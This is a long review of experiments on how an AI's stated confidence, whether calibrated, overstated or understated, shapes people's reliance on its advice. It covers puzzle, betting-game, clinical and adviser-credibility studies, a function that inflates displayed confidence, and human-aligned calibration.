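| Wrong | Low | 4 | Gave up 13% |

People were more than three times as likely to accept a right correction when the AI was highly confident as when it was doubtful. They were also about two and a half times as likely to give up a right answer for a confident wrong one.

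### Doubt about right answers cost the most

Net accuracy gains calculated from these counts are about 21 points on matched puzzles and 2 on mismatched ones, close to the published 20 and 2. On matched puzzles, people gained about 23 points by correcting wrong answers and lost 2 by abandoning right ones. On mismatched puzzles, they gained only 8 and lost 5. About four-fifths of the gap between the two kinds of puzzle therefore came from people rejecting right advice because the AI sounded doubtful.

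The reason is that about three-quarters of people's first answers were wrong on the puzzles the AI got right, so they had many mistakes to correct and few right answers to lose. In the city-photo task, where about 65% of people's first answers were right, overconfidence and underconfidence did roughly equal harm.

People this weak at a task would do better to follow an AI that is right half the time, whatever its confidence label. Copying every answer would have given a score of 50%, while participants' final accuracy was roughly 40% by the counts. If people had responded to high confidence on all 20 puzzles as they did on these seven, an AI that always claimed high confidence would have raised their accuracy by about 17 points, compared with about 12 for the AI with mixed labels. That calculation assumes that the puzzles were interchangeable, and they may not have been. Still, it suggests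 that the results conflict less with earlier work by Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou than Fregosi and colleagues imply. The earlier work found that overstated confidence can help.

### One AI and different puzzles

Every participant used the same AI, so the comparison between matched and mismatched answers is not a comparison between a good AI and a bad one. The AI was right on four of its seven high-confidence answers, two of its five medium ones and four of its eight low ones. Its confidence therefore separated right answers from wrong ones barely better than chance, with an AUC of about 0.53. The researchers sorted the answers into matched and mismatched after deciding which were right, and no user could have sorted them that way in advance.

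People who tend to follow confident advice will do better on the matched answers than on the mismatched ones, however well calibrated the AI is. The gap between 20 and 2 points measures how strongly people respond to the labels. It does not estimate how much they would gain by switching from a miscalibrated AI to a calibrated one, because even a calibrated AI gives some mismatched answers.

The AI was right on four of the seven mismatched puzzles and four of the eight matched ones, so someone who copied every answer would have done slightly better on the mismatched set. This supports the paper's main claim, since the quality of the advice cannot explain the gap.

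The study cannot separate the effect of mismatch from the effect of confidence. Among wrong answers, the mismatched cases and the high-confidence cases are the same three puzzles, so both columns show 0.46 with the same interval. The matched and low-confidence columns both show 0.14. Among right answers, the mismatched cases are the low-confidence ones. The findings that mismatch increases overreliance and that high confidence increases overreliance are therefore the same result.

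The results suggest that participants believed the AI's confidence labels, because they rejected right answers it was unsure of and accepted wrong answers it was sure of. Fregosi and colleagues propose that participants may have sensed the mismatch between confidence and correctness without being told about it, and rejected advice for that reason, but participants who sensed it would have done the opposite in both cases.

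People also rated matched advice as slightly more useful, which is the other evidence for such a sense. Part of that difference comes from the mix of labels, because people liked confident advice, and half of the matched answers had high confidence, compared with three of the seven mismatched ones. If ratings had depended on the label alone, the averages would have been 2.18 for matched advice and 2.13 for mismatched advice. The actual averages were 2.21 and 2.09, which leaves an unexplained difference of 0.08 on a four-point scale. People may have noticed something, but the particular puzzles in each condition could also account for a difference that small.

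Each condition used different puzzles. Going by the published odds, people's first answers were right about 37% of the time on the puzzles that the AI got wrong with high confidence, and about 26% of the time on those it got wrong with low confidence. These two figures are rougher than the others, but they suggest that the first group was easier. People normally hold on to their answers more when puzzles are easier, so the difference in difficulty probably doesn't explain why they gave up more answers when the AI was confidently wrong. A convincing wrong option could explain it, and with only three confident wrong answers, one such puzzle would make a large difference. The published intervals don't cover this risk. They treat the 184 people's answers as separate observations and describe how precisely the study measured responses to these 20 puzzles, not how people would respond to others.

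Fregosi and colleagues also fixed the order of the puzzles, keeping wrong and mismatched advice out of the first three so that people would not lose trust early. Because only two right answers had medium confidence, at least one of the four confident right answers must have come in those first three puzzles, when participants had no reason yet to doubt the AI. The researchers acknowledge that learning or question difficulty may have confounded the results, and they recommend random ordering in future work.

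No group saw the advice without a confidence label, so the experiment can't show whether this AI's labels left people better or worse off than advice with no labels would have. The medium-confidence answers can't serve as that comparison, because "moderately confident" is itself a label.

### Experts and misleading figures

The puzzle solvers scored close to chance, so the results are hard to apply to people who know their subject. No experiment repeating the puzzle design with clinicians has turned up, but several studies resemble part of it.

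The study closest in method is *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues, 2026). In it, 20 radiology residents read 15 written breast-imaging cases, which ChatGPT had generated and two radiologists had checked. The cases came with AI estimates of cancer risk and short interpretations. For each case, half of the residents saw an estimate that agreed with the radiologists' judgment, and the other half saw one that was wrong by 33 to 80 percentage points. Every case therefore appeared with both kinds of estimate, which removes the main weakness of the puzzle study.

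Residents chose the right management, such as a biopsy or routine screening, in 84.0% of cases when the AI's estimate was good and 67.3% when it was misleading. Nearly all of the drop came from residents early in their training, whose accuracy fell from 77.3% to 45.3%. Advanced residents, who had completed a rotation in breast radiology, scored 90.7% and 89.3%. They also noticed the misleading estimates, and their median confidence in the AI's estimate fell from 5 out of 5 to 1, while that of the early-stage residents fell only from 4 to 3.

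The study had only ten residents in each training group, and its reference answers came from the two radiologists rather than from biopsies. Its cancer risk figure also differs from the confidence labels in the puzzle study, because a low risk shown beside a malignant lesion is itself a wrong answer. The residents' study did not test right advice given with too little confidence, which caused most of the harm in the puzzles.

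*Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2025), another breast cancer study, showed participants how confident the AI was in its own recommendations, which were right about 80% of the time. Low confidence scores made participants less likely to agree with the AI and slower to reach a diagnosis. High scores did not significantly increase agreement, but they were associated with a very small fall in diagnostic performance. The paper attributes the fall to possible overreliance, although that is hard to reconcile with the lack of a clear rise in agreement. The effect of low scores is better supported, and it fits the puzzle solvers' tendency to reject advice the AI was unsure of.

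Physicians reading chest X-rays seem to have cared less about the AI's stated confidence. Prinster and Mahmood (2024), in *Care to Explain?*, found no evidence that it affected how sure physicians were of their own diagnoses or how useful they found the AI, whereas the puzzle solvers' ratings of usefulness depended heavily on the confidence label. According to AuntMinnie's *Radiologists prefer local AI advice over global*, 220 physicians each read eight X-rays with advice from a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. They also had the image and the patient's history, so they had more information to use than the AI's confidence.

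Some experiments that sound relevant use the word "confidence" for something else. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compares people at the United States Military Academy with the general public in ten aircraft identifications. It randomised whether the advice was right and, separately, whether participants read that the adviser had been extensively tested or was still in testing. The testing information describes the adviser's track record, which stays the same however sure the adviser is about a particular aircraft.

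Experts also vary widely in how willing they are to follow an AI. In *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, radiologists missed 2.7% of abnormalities when they read chest X-rays unaided, and between 20.7% and 33.0% when the AI wrongly reported that nothing was there. Dermatologists in *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* mostly kept their own answers. They switched in only 139 of the 1,384 cases (10%) in which they were wrong and the AI was right, and didn't switch in 487 of the 569 cases (86%) in which they were right and the AI was wrong. The puzzle solvers accepted 18% of right corrections even when the AI was unsure. If the dermatologists are typical, a low confidence label would change little because experts already rarely follow the AI, and a high one might help by getting them to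 accept more of its right answers.

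## Five misleading confidence scores in a betting game

Most people who judged the city photos without feedback never noticed that the AI's confidence scores were inaccurate. In an experiment by Dhuliawala and colleagues, people bet money on each question and then learned whether the AI had been right. Five misleading scores early in the session cut their earnings on later questions by about a fifth. Bets fell more after confident wrong answers than after unconfident right ones, but the design can't show how much of that difference came from the confidence and how much from the wrong answers. Older experiments on human advisers separate these effects better, and they show that overconfidence reduces trust in an adviser only if people find out about the errors.

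### Bets on questions nobody could answer

Each participant saw 60 questions, each with an AI's answer and a confidence percentage. They judged whether the answer was right, bet up to 10 cents on that judgement, and then learned the outcome. They won the amount they had bet if their judgement was correct and lost it otherwise. The average session took 6.7 minutes, or about seven seconds a question.

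One sample question asks which painting was discovered in a hidden vault in 2020, and the AI answers "The Forgotten Masterpiece" by Michael Chen with 91% confidence. The question is made up. Dhuliawala and colleagues first tried real trivia, but participants looked up the answers to win more money. The researchers then had ChatGPT write trivia and mathematics questions that sound answerable but lack a key piece of information, and removed any that an expert might be able to answer. Unlike people in an answer-first design, participants therefore had no answer of their own to compare with the AI's. They could judge the AI's answer only by its confidence score and by how the AI had done so far.

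The AI was a simulation that followed fixed rules:

| Type of question | Chance that the AI is right | Confidence when right | Confidence when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 70% | 45–85% | 20–55% |
| Confident error | 0% | – | 70–100% |
| Unconfident right answer | 100% | 10–40% | – |

Within each range, every score was equally likely. Dhuliawala and colleagues call the ordinary questions calibrated, but the rules make the AI underconfident on them. It states 57% confidence on average and is right 70% of the time. Every answer with a score above 55% is right, every answer below 45% is wrong, and about two in three of those in between are right. That gives an expected calibration error (ECE) of roughly 0.25. The paper reports 0.29%, which is probably a proportion with a percent sign added by mistake.

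The ordinary scores distinguished the AI's right answers from its wrong ones very well, with an AUC of about 0.96, compared with 0.53 for the AI in the puzzle experiment. A user who called the AI right whenever its score was above 45% would be correct 91% of the time. A user who took the scores at face value and used a 50% cutoff would still be correct 87% of the time. The misleading questions therefore disrupted a signal much more useful than the scores in the other experiments.

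### What the five scores did

The 39 people in the control group saw only ordinary questions. A second group of 30 saw ten ordinary questions, then five that the AI got wrong with high confidence, then 45 more ordinary questions. At the same point, a third group of 40 saw five questions that the AI got right with low confidence.

People in the control group quickly learned to bet more. They bet 7 cents on average and judged the AI correctly 89% of the time, while the group that saw confident errors bet 5 cents and judged it correctly 78% of the time. After the fifteenth question, the control group earned 5.2 cents per question, the group that saw unconfident right answers earned 4.2, and the group that saw confident errors earned 4.0.

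Dhuliawala and colleagues also compared people with their own earlier behaviour, using an interrupted time series analysis, which fits a trend to a person's bets and estimates how far they drop at a given point, here after question 15. The drop after five confident errors was 1.4 cents.

The lasting damage to people's judgement was probably smaller than the 11-point gap suggests. Elsewhere in the paper, the group with five confident errors answered correctly 86% of the time up to question 40 and 90% after that, compared with 92% throughout for the control group. The lower averages probably include the first 15 questions, when everyone was still learning and one group had five questions where the score didn't help. That group's bets, however, were still about 1.5 cents below the control group's in the last 20 questions.

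### From one to nine confident errors

Dhuliawala and colleagues varied the number of confident errors to see how the harm grows. The table shows earnings from the 19th question onwards.

| Confident errors | People | Total earned | Earned per question | Estimated drop in bets | Average bet, up to question 40 | Correct, up to question 40 | Average bet, after question 40 | Correct, after question 40 |
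|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 39 | 207¢ | 5.3¢ | – | 6.6¢ | 92% | 6.8¢ | 92% |
| 1 | 27 | 188¢ | 4.8¢ | 0.5¢ (not significant) | 6.2¢ | 87% | 6.4¢ | 88% |
| 3 | 39 | 193¢ | 5.0¢ | 0.8¢ | 5.9¢ | 84% | 5.9¢ | 82% |
| 5 | 30 | 158¢ | 4.0¢ | 1.4¢ | 5.4¢ | 86% | 5.3¢ | 90% |
| 7 | 30 | 147¢ | 3.7¢ | 1.2¢ | 5.5¢ | 80% | 5.5¢ | 86% |
| 9 | 30 | 118¢ | 2.9¢ | 0.9¢ | 5.6¢ | 72% | 5.8¢ | 84% |

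Seeing nine confident errors reduced people's later earnings by 43%, compared with 24% for five. Bets stopped falling after five errors, and the further losses came from worse judgement. People who saw three errors earned slightly more than people who saw one, but with about 30 people in a group, differences of 0.2 cents per question are small enough to be chance.

Timing probably exaggerates the trend. If the errors always began at question 11, the one-error group had eight questions between its error and the start of the earnings count, while the nine-error group had none after its last error. People in the nine-error group were still adjusting when the count began. In the last 20 questions they got 84% right, a few points below the groups with one or five errors and slightly above the group with three.

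Earnings depend on both the size of the bets and the quality of the judgements. If the two are unrelated, a person earns about:

average bet × (2 × share correct − 1)

This gives 5.6 cents for the control group and 4.1 for the five-error group, both close to the published figures. If the five-error group had judged as well as the control group but kept its smaller bets, it would have earned about 4.5 cents. So roughly three-quarters of the gap between the groups came from betting less and one-quarter from judging worse.

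In this game, anyone who is right more than half the time earns the most on average by always betting the full 10 cents, and the best possible judge would average 8.3 cents that way. But people who had just watched the AI fail five times in a row couldn't know that it would not happen again. Betting less cost them money only because the fault never returned.

Distrust also spread to another type of question. Dhuliawala and colleagues gave 62 people trivia and mathematics questions and put confident errors into only one type. Bets fell by 0.94 cents on that type and by 0.53 cents on the other, so more than half of the drop carried over. Later bets averaged 5.0 cents on the affected type and 5.4 cents on the other.

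The same team trained models to predict each bet. One that used only the current confidence score missed by 2.9 cents on average, hardly better than guessing the same amount every time (3.2 cents). Adding a summary of the person's earlier bets and judgements cut the error to 2.0 cents. Some of this gain arises because people who bet more tend to keep doing so, so it doesn't cleanly measure how past errors affect trust.

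### Why confident errors cost more trust

Dhuliawala and colleagues conclude that confident errors reduce trust more than unconfident right answers do. They cite research in which people judged those who underrated themselves more kindly than those who overrated themselves, but warn that findings about people may not apply to AI. Users may also react this way because accepting a false answer usually does more harm than checking a right one.

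Within the game, overconfident and underconfident answers were equally harmful to players. Someone who had learned to follow the scores would bet that a confident wrong answer was right and that an unconfident right answer was wrong, and would lose both bets.

But confident errors also made the AI less accurate. On ordinary questions it was right 70% of the time. After 15 questions, it had been right about 47% of the time for a participant who had seen five confident errors, and about 80% of the time for one who had seen five unconfident right answers. Even a participant who ignored the scores and just counted right answers would have lost more trust after the confident errors.

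The run of errors would also have looked stranger than the run of correct answers. An AI with 70% accuracy gets five answers in a row wrong about once in 400 attempts, and five in a row right about once in six. Participants therefore had good reason to think something had broken after the errors, and much less reason after the correct answers.

The experiment shows that a burst of confident errors does lasting damage, but not how much of the damage comes from overconfidence rather than from the errors themselves. Separating the two would have required a group that saw five wrong answers with low confidence scores, and the experiment had no such group.

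The bets are also an imperfect measure of trust. People bet on their own judgement of whether the AI was right, so someone with no trust in it could still bet 10 cents that it was wrong. A smaller bet shows that the person was less sure how to read the score, but it may not mean that they trusted the AI less.

The earnings support the claim less than the bets do. Unconfident right answers cost people 1.0 cent per question and confident errors 1.2 cents, a difference no bigger than the unexplained one between the groups with one and three errors. The people who saw unconfident right answers lost almost as much even though their bets stayed closer to the control group's, so their judgement probably got worse. They had learned that a low score could accompany a right answer, which makes later low scores harder to interpret.

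### Confidence as a sign of knowledge

The participants started out willing to believe the scores. Psychologists call this tendency the confidence heuristic, a rule of thumb by which people assume that a more confident adviser knows more and is right more often. Thomas and McFadyen introduced the term in a theoretical paper, and Price and Stone (2004) later used it independently in *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers*. Price and Stone asked college students to compare two fictional financial advisers, who each estimated the chance that each of 24 stocks would rise. One adviser was reasonably well calibrated. The other always favoured the same outcome as the first but with more confidence, giving an 80% chance, for example, where the first gave 65%.

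Both advisers were right about the same 18 stocks. Two-thirds of the participants said they would rather hire the overconfident one, according to Wake Forest University's *WFU study finds preference for overconfident financial advisors* (2001), a report on the work before its publication. Participants also credited the overconfident adviser with more correct predictions.

This happened even though the students saw how each stock turned out. Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013), in *Cheap talk and credibility*, offer several explanations. The students made no predictions of their own and apparently had no money at stake, so they had little reason to keep track. The 15-point gap between the advisers may have been too small to notice. And 18 of the 24 stocks rose. Each time, a forecast of 80% looked closer to the truth than one of 65%, so a student who judged stock by stock would have seen the bolder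 adviser ahead most of the time.

The heuristic is sensible if confident people know more. Pulford, Colman and colleagues (2018), in *The Persuasive Power of Knowledge*, tested this with pairs of students who had a common interest in the right answer. In one experiment, 56 students tried to pick a suspect from nine photographs. One member of each pair had a police-style composite picture that closely resembled the suspect, and the other had a poor likeness. They could talk for up to two minutes but not show each other their pictures. Each earned 40p if both chose the right face, 20p if they agreed on a wrong face, and nothing if they disagreed.

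People with the good picture were more confident (70 versus 57 out of 100) and persuaded their partners on 61% of trials, compared with 32% for people with the poor picture. The effect was much stronger in a simpler task, where 82 students judged which of two shapes was closer in size to a target. The better-informed person prevailed on 86% of trials and the worse-informed one on 8%. Another 78 students did the shape task either face to face or by instant messaging. The better-informed person prevailed on 85% of trials, with no significant difference between the two channels.

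The instant-messaging result suggests that persuasion doesn't require tone of voice or facial expression, which is relevant to written advice from an AI. But Pulford and colleagues varied people's knowledge and let confidence follow from it, so partners differed in both. Over instant messaging, people seldom discussed how sure they were. The better-informed partner usually suggested an answer first (on 73% of trials across both channels), and people who did so more often were more persuasive. A chatbot always suggests an answer first, because the user has asked it for one.

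The heuristic has exceptions. *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise* reports that people who think reflectively regard moderately confident advisers as more expert than highly confident ones. Advisers who make several predictions can also seem more expert by being less confident on average and varying their confidence more from one prediction to the next.

### When people learn about the errors

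Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues (2007), in *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility*, found that a known error hurts a confident witness's credibility more than a hesitant one's. Jarrett (2007), in *Courtroom confidence backfires when a witness makes an error*, describes the two experiments. In one, 48 students read a version of a court transcript in which a key witness was either absolutely sure or uncertain. They believed the sure witness more when the testimony contained no error. In half of the versions, the witness got the time of a theft wrong by an hour and a half, and students who read those versions believed the uncertain witness more.

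In the other experiment, 103 people judged two witnesses who gave conflicting accounts of a car accident. At first they believed the confident witness. After learning that both witnesses had been mistaken about what they were doing earlier that day, they believed the unconfident one more. Both witnesses had made the same kind of mistake, so this experiment doesn't have the difference in accuracy that complicates the betting game.

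Sah and colleagues tested the same idea with money at stake. Using the answer-first design, they asked 184 people to estimate the weights of ten people from head-and-shoulders photographs, with advice from someone who had supposedly seen the whole body. For the first five photographs, the adviser was either always right or always wrong by 20 to 40 pounds and stated either about 95% or about 30% confidence, in all four combinations. Participants learned the true weight each time and afterwards rated the adviser on competence, trustworthiness and similar qualities.

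| Adviser | Average credibility rating |
|---|---|
| Confident and right | 4.00 |
| Unsure and right | 3.67 |
| Unsure and wrong | 2.84 |
| Confident and wrong | 2.23 |

The betting game lacks this comparison. Among advisers who were always wrong, confidence lowered the rating by 0.61. Among advisers who were always right, doubt lowered it by 0.33. A second study with free feedback found a similar penalty for confident errors (0.59), but the penalty for doubtful right answers (0.14) was not statistically reliable. These results support the conclusion that Dhuliawala and colleagues drew from the bets. But the ratings of right and wrong advisers differed by 1.31 in the first study and 1.65 in the second, more than twice as much as any of these penalties. If people judge AI systems as they judged these advisers, much of the trust lost in the betting game came from the wrong answers themselves.

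Confidence also affected people's opinions of the adviser more than their behavior. Sah and colleagues measured how far people moved from their first estimate as a share of the distance to the adviser's, so 0 means no change and 1 means full adoption. In the first study, people moved 0.84 of that distance for accurate advisers and 0.54 for inaccurate ones, and the adviser's confidence made no significant difference. The measure ignores direction, so it also counts people who moved away from advice they had come to distrust.

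### When feedback is missing or has a price

The second study also varied whether people could find out how accurate the adviser was. Its 377 participants saw five photographs. Some got free feedback on each, some got none, and some could buy it with one of the lottery tickets they earned for good estimates. The figures show how far people moved their estimates after seeing the advice.

| Feedback | Confident adviser | Unsure adviser | Accurate adviser | Inaccurate adviser |
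|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.82 | 0.53 |
| None | 0.93 | 0.60 | 0.77 | 0.79 |
| One ticket per photograph | 0.77 | 0.54 | No significant difference | No significant difference |

When feedback was free, the adviser's accuracy mattered and confidence had no significant effect. Without feedback, people followed confident advisers almost completely, whether they were right or wrong. When feedback cost a ticket, people again followed the confident adviser more. Gaertig and Simmons (2023) similarly describe the wider research as showing that people prefer overconfident advisers to well-calibrated ones, at least when feedback on accuracy is hard to get.

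People were also less likely to check advisers who sounded sure. Over the five photographs, 35% of participants with a confident adviser bought feedback at least once, compared with 53% of those with an unsure one. The average number of purchases was 0.63 with a confident adviser and 1.58 with an unsure one. Participants who bought no feedback moved 0.83 of the way toward a confident adviser's advice and 0.42 of the way toward an unsure adviser's. Those who bought some moved about equally far for both (0.67 and 0.68), though people who chose to pay may have been more careful to begin with.

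The betting game showed participants every confident error, whether or not they would have checked the answer. In everyday use, people have to choose which answers to check, and people in the weight study were least inclined to pay to check confident wrong answers. Many errors therefore go unnoticed, and the distrust that followed five known errors in the game may take far longer to develop.

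## When overstated confidence made users more accurate

Following confident advisers, as people did in the weight study, is dangerous when the adviser is wrong, but it could help people who ignore advice that is usually right. Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022) tested this in *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration*. They made an AI's stated confidence higher than its accuracy justified, and participants' final answers became more accurate. The gain was clearest where the AI was much better than the people it advised. The most likely explanation is that people had been using good advice too little.

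### Four tasks and an AI made from other people's answers

The four tasks each had 32 questions with two possible answers. Participants picked the art period of a painting, the US city in a photograph, whether a Reddit comment was sarcastic, or whether a person described by census data had a high income. The study used the answer-first design, so participants first moved a pointer along a slider with one answer at each end and "no idea" in the middle. The AI's advice then appeared as a mark on the same slider, and they could move their pointer again.

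Vodrahalli and colleagues did not train a model to produce the "AI" advice. They averaged the answers of an earlier group who had worked alone, so that the advice would be less confident on hard questions. The advice was roughly calibrated, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.074. They told participants that it was about 80% accurate but never whether an individual answer was right.

The table shows the data they collected first, with the AI's original confidence displayed. The last column is an estimate of how often the AI would be right when it and the user disagree on a two-choice question, if their errors were independent.

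| Task | People | Responses changed after advice | Accuracy before advice | Accuracy after advice | AI's accuracy | AI right in disagreements |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Art | 68 | 52% | 63.7% | 75.5% | 90% | about 84% |
| Cities | 79 | 56% | 70.7% | 77.1% | 87% | about 74% |
| Sarcasm | 49 | 35% | 72.7% | 76.1% | 78% | about 57% |
| Census | 50 | 48% | 70.1% | 73.6% | 78% | about 60% |

On every task, the average participant would have done better by copying the AI, by about 14 points on art and 10 on cities, but only 2 on sarcasm. These gaps use the AI's accuracy from the later experiments. Its accuracy in this first round may have differed slightly because the researchers added a little random noise to each person's advice. Participants had also heard that the art and cities advice was less accurate than it really was, which gave them a reason to rely on it less.

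### Whether people move, and how far

People changed their responses only about half the time, so Vodrahalli and colleagues modelled the user in two stages. In the activation stage, the person decides whether to move the slider's pointer. In the integration stage, a person who has decided to move it chooses how far. A response counted as changed if the pointer moved more than 3.5%, the pointer's own width, so the changes include cases where people kept their answer but became more or less sure of it.

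They trained a small neural network for each stage. Each had 12 inputs, including the person's first confidence, the AI's confidence, whether the two agreed, and the person's age, education and expectation of how well the AI would do. On held-out participants, the activation network separated those who moved from those who didn't with an AUC above 0.8. The integration network explained 73% of the variation in how far people moved.

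The activation network also showed a risk of overconfidence. It predicted that people were most likely to change their answer, or become more or less sure of it, when the AI was confidently wrong. Most people's first answers were right, so confident wrong advice usually contradicted them, and this often made them less sure even when they kept their answer.

### The function that inflates confidence

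Vodrahalli and colleagues then looked for a way to change the displayed confidence so that these simulated users would do better. They used this function:

g(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−sign(A) × (a|A| + b)))

A = ln(p / (1 − p)) is the log-odds of the AI's original confidence p in one of the two answers. It is positive when the AI favours that answer and negative when it favours the other. The parameter a multiplies the log-odds, and b adds a fixed amount of confidence in whichever answer the AI prefers. Setting a = 1 and b = 0 leaves the original confidence unchanged.

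With a = 1 and b = 1, an answer with 60% confidence has log-odds of 0.405, which becomes 1.405, so the display shows about 80%. For an answer with 90% confidence, the log-odds rise from 2.197 to 3.197, and the display shows about 96%. An answer barely above 50% is shown as 73%, so the display never shows a confidence between 50% and 73%. The AI's recommended answer never changes. As long as a is above zero, the order of the AI's confidence scores stays the same too, so discrimination is unaffected.

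The researchers chose a and b to minimise the simulated users' log loss, which heavily penalises confident wrong answers. They don't report the fitted values, but they show a curve that jumps sharply at the point where the AI is undecided, and they attribute the jump to a large b. Because of the jump, the AI displayed substantial confidence even when it was nearly guessing.

In simulation, the fitted function raised final accuracy by 1.9 points. The gain was 0.7 points when the researchers lowered the advice's accuracy to 75% and 3.1 points when they raised it to 85%.

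### Results with real users

For the main experiment, Vodrahalli and colleagues recruited 50 new people in the United States for each task and randomly showed each person either the AI's original confidence or an inflated version. They report that the inflated version improved people's accuracy and confidence on nearly all tasks, with larger gains on art and cities. The share of responses that people changed rose by an average of 3.3%. They show the results for each task only in a chart, without the numbers.

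They then tested the same function on people in the United Kingdom, 50 for each of the two tasks on which the AI was strongest. The table gives the difference between the groups with inflated and original confidence.

| Task (UK) | Final accuracy | Confidence in the right answer (scale from −1 to 1) | Responses changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Art | +8.5 points | +0.150 | +10.1 points |
| Cities | +1.7 points | +0.140 | +16.9 points |
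| Both | +5.2 points | +0.149 | +14.3 points |

In the combined US and UK data, inflating the AI's confidence produced statistically significant gains in users' accuracy (p = 0.009) and confidence (p = 4 × 10⁻¹¹). The researchers report no significance test of inflation for any single task or for either country alone. Their other p-value, about 0.000004, is for the benefit of getting advice at all.

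The gain in confidence is less impressive than its p-value makes it look. Inflating the AI's confidence moves its mark towards the end of the slider, so people who move towards the mark end up nearer the end too. The measure averages people's confidence, counting it as positive for right answers and negative for wrong ones, so it can rise even if people also become surer of their mistakes.

The accuracy results come from small groups of about 25 people per display on each task. A smaller test in the appendix shows how much such groups can differ before they see any advice. In it, 100 people did the art task, each with one of four displays. Two displays showed the same confidence for every question, one equivalent to 75% and the other to 97.5%.

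| Display | People | Responses changed | Accuracy before advice | Accuracy after advice | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original confidence | 25 | 42% | 69.0% | 79.2% | 10.2 points |
| Fitted inflation | 28 | 54% | 69.9% | 82.7% | 12.8 points |
| Always 75% | 23 | 57% | 63.2% | 79.8% | 16.6 points |
| Always 97.5% | 24 | 36% | 70.3% | 81.5% | 11.2 points |

The group that always saw 75% started about six points behind the others, so its large gain may only reflect having more mistakes to correct. The inflated display beat the original one by 3.5 points in final accuracy. Even if every answer were independent, the standard error of that difference would be about 2 points, so the difference could easily be due to chance. Vodrahalli and colleagues prefer an analysis that sorts responses into 21 bins by the person's first answer and weights each bin equally. There, the gain is 28.5 points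 with the inflated display and 19.0 with the original. But equal weighting counts rare first answers, such as confident mistakes, as heavily as common ones, so those figures overstate what a typical user would gain.

The constant displays gave users no way to tell which answers to doubt, but people who saw them were about as accurate as everyone else. The AI was right 90% of the time and no group got above 83%, so on this task anything that made people follow the AI more was likely to help, whether or not the confidence was informative.

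The participants may also have had little reason to use the advice carefully. The main text describes a bonus for confident right answers, but the formula in the appendix counts only the response given before the advice. If that formula is correct, the answers participants gave after seeing the advice did not affect their pay.

### The user who discounts advice

Inflated confidence can help a user like the one in the worked example, who is right 65% of the time and has an AI that is right 90% of the time on half of the questions and 50% of the time on the rest. Suppose this user switches to the AI's answer only when its stated confidence is above 95%. If the AI states its confidence accurately, the user never switches and scores 65%. If the AI overstates every figure by 10 points, it shows 100% for the stronger answers and 60% for the weaker ones. The user then adopts only the stronger answers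 and scores 77.5%, the same as a user who takes accurate figures at face value.

Overstated confidence corrects this user's mistake because it offsets their tendency to give the AI too little weight. Vodrahalli and colleagues work out the general case for a user who either keeps their own response or adopts the AI's exactly, and who adopts it only when the AI is at least 10 percentage points more confident. Suppose that user is 70% confident, the AI is 75% confident, and both are well calibrated. The user keeps their own response, although the AI's is more accurate. If the AI displayed 81% instead, the user would adopt its response, and their expected log loss would fall from 0.61 to 0.57.

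But the correction doesn't help when the AI is nearly guessing. If the AI is only 55% sure and the user has no idea, the AI would have to claim more than 60% to influence the user, and the loss from the false confidence cancels the gain. The best display for this user shows the AI's near-guesses at their true confidence. The fitted function instead inflated near-guesses the most because its b was large. By the same reasoning, the best display for a user who trusts the AI too much would understate the AI's confidence.

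People may also discount advice because of how they read probabilities. Vodrahalli and colleagues suggest that someone who sees 70% may not realize how much better that is than a coin toss. *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025) takes a related approach based on prospect theory, which holds that people underweight high probabilities. Calibrating the scores was not enough on its own, but also adjusting them for this underweighting brought people's decisions closer to the AI's predictions. People's stated trust in the AI did not change.

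Overstating confidence was probably safer with this advice than it would be with a real AI, because the advice was an average of other people's answers. When that average was wrong, most participants were usually wrong too, so there were few correct answers for the advice to change. A real model may be confidently wrong on questions its users can answer easily, and inflating its confidence would then do more harm.

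### Human-aligned calibration

The finding that uncalibrated confidence could help led to a theory of why calibrated confidence might fall short. In *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making*, Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2023) consider a user who has their own view, sometimes based on information the AI lacks. They call this user rational if higher confidence, whether the user's or the AI's, never makes the user less willing to act. They prove that in infinitely many situations no rational user can make the best decisions, even though the AI is perfectly calibrated and the user's own confidence is a sensible guide.

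In a made-up example, a doctor decides whether to treat each of 400 patients, and the AI states a 40% or 60% chance that the patient will benefit. The table shows how many of the 100 patients in each cell benefit.

| | AI says 40% | AI says 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor doubtful | 10 benefit | 80 benefit |
| Doctor confident | 70 benefit | 40 benefit |

The AI is calibrated, because 80 of the 200 patients it gives a 40% chance of benefiting do benefit, as do 120 of the 200 it gives a 60% chance. The doctor's confidence is informative too, since 55% of patients benefit when the doctor is confident and 45% when the doctor is doubtful. But when both are optimistic, only 40% benefit, perhaps because the same symptom misled both. The best policy is to treat only when exactly one of them is optimistic, which gives the right decision for 300 of the 400 patients (75%). But a doctor who treats when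 only one is optimistic will naturally also treat when both are, and the best policy of that kind gets 280 right (70%).

As a remedy, they propose making the AI's confidence human-aligned. This means that if the user and the AI are both at least as confident of an outcome in one case as in another, the outcome must be at least as likely in the first case. A rational user can then make the best decisions, and small violations of this rule reduce the quality of those decisions by only a proportionally small amount. One way to achieve this alignment is multicalibration, which here means calibrating the AI separately for each level of the user's own confidence. In the example, the AI would show a doubtful doctor 10% or 80% and a confident one 70% or 40%. Every figure remains calibrated, and a doctor who treats above 50% gets 75% of decisions right. The drawback is that the AI needs a measure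 of the user's confidence before it states its own.

The theory explains a different problem from the one that inflation solved. Alignment depends only on the order of the AI's figures, and the inflating function keeps that order, so it leaves alignment unchanged. Even honest, aligned figures would not help the user who switches only above 95%, because the theory shows that a good policy exists for a rational user, not that real users will adopt it.

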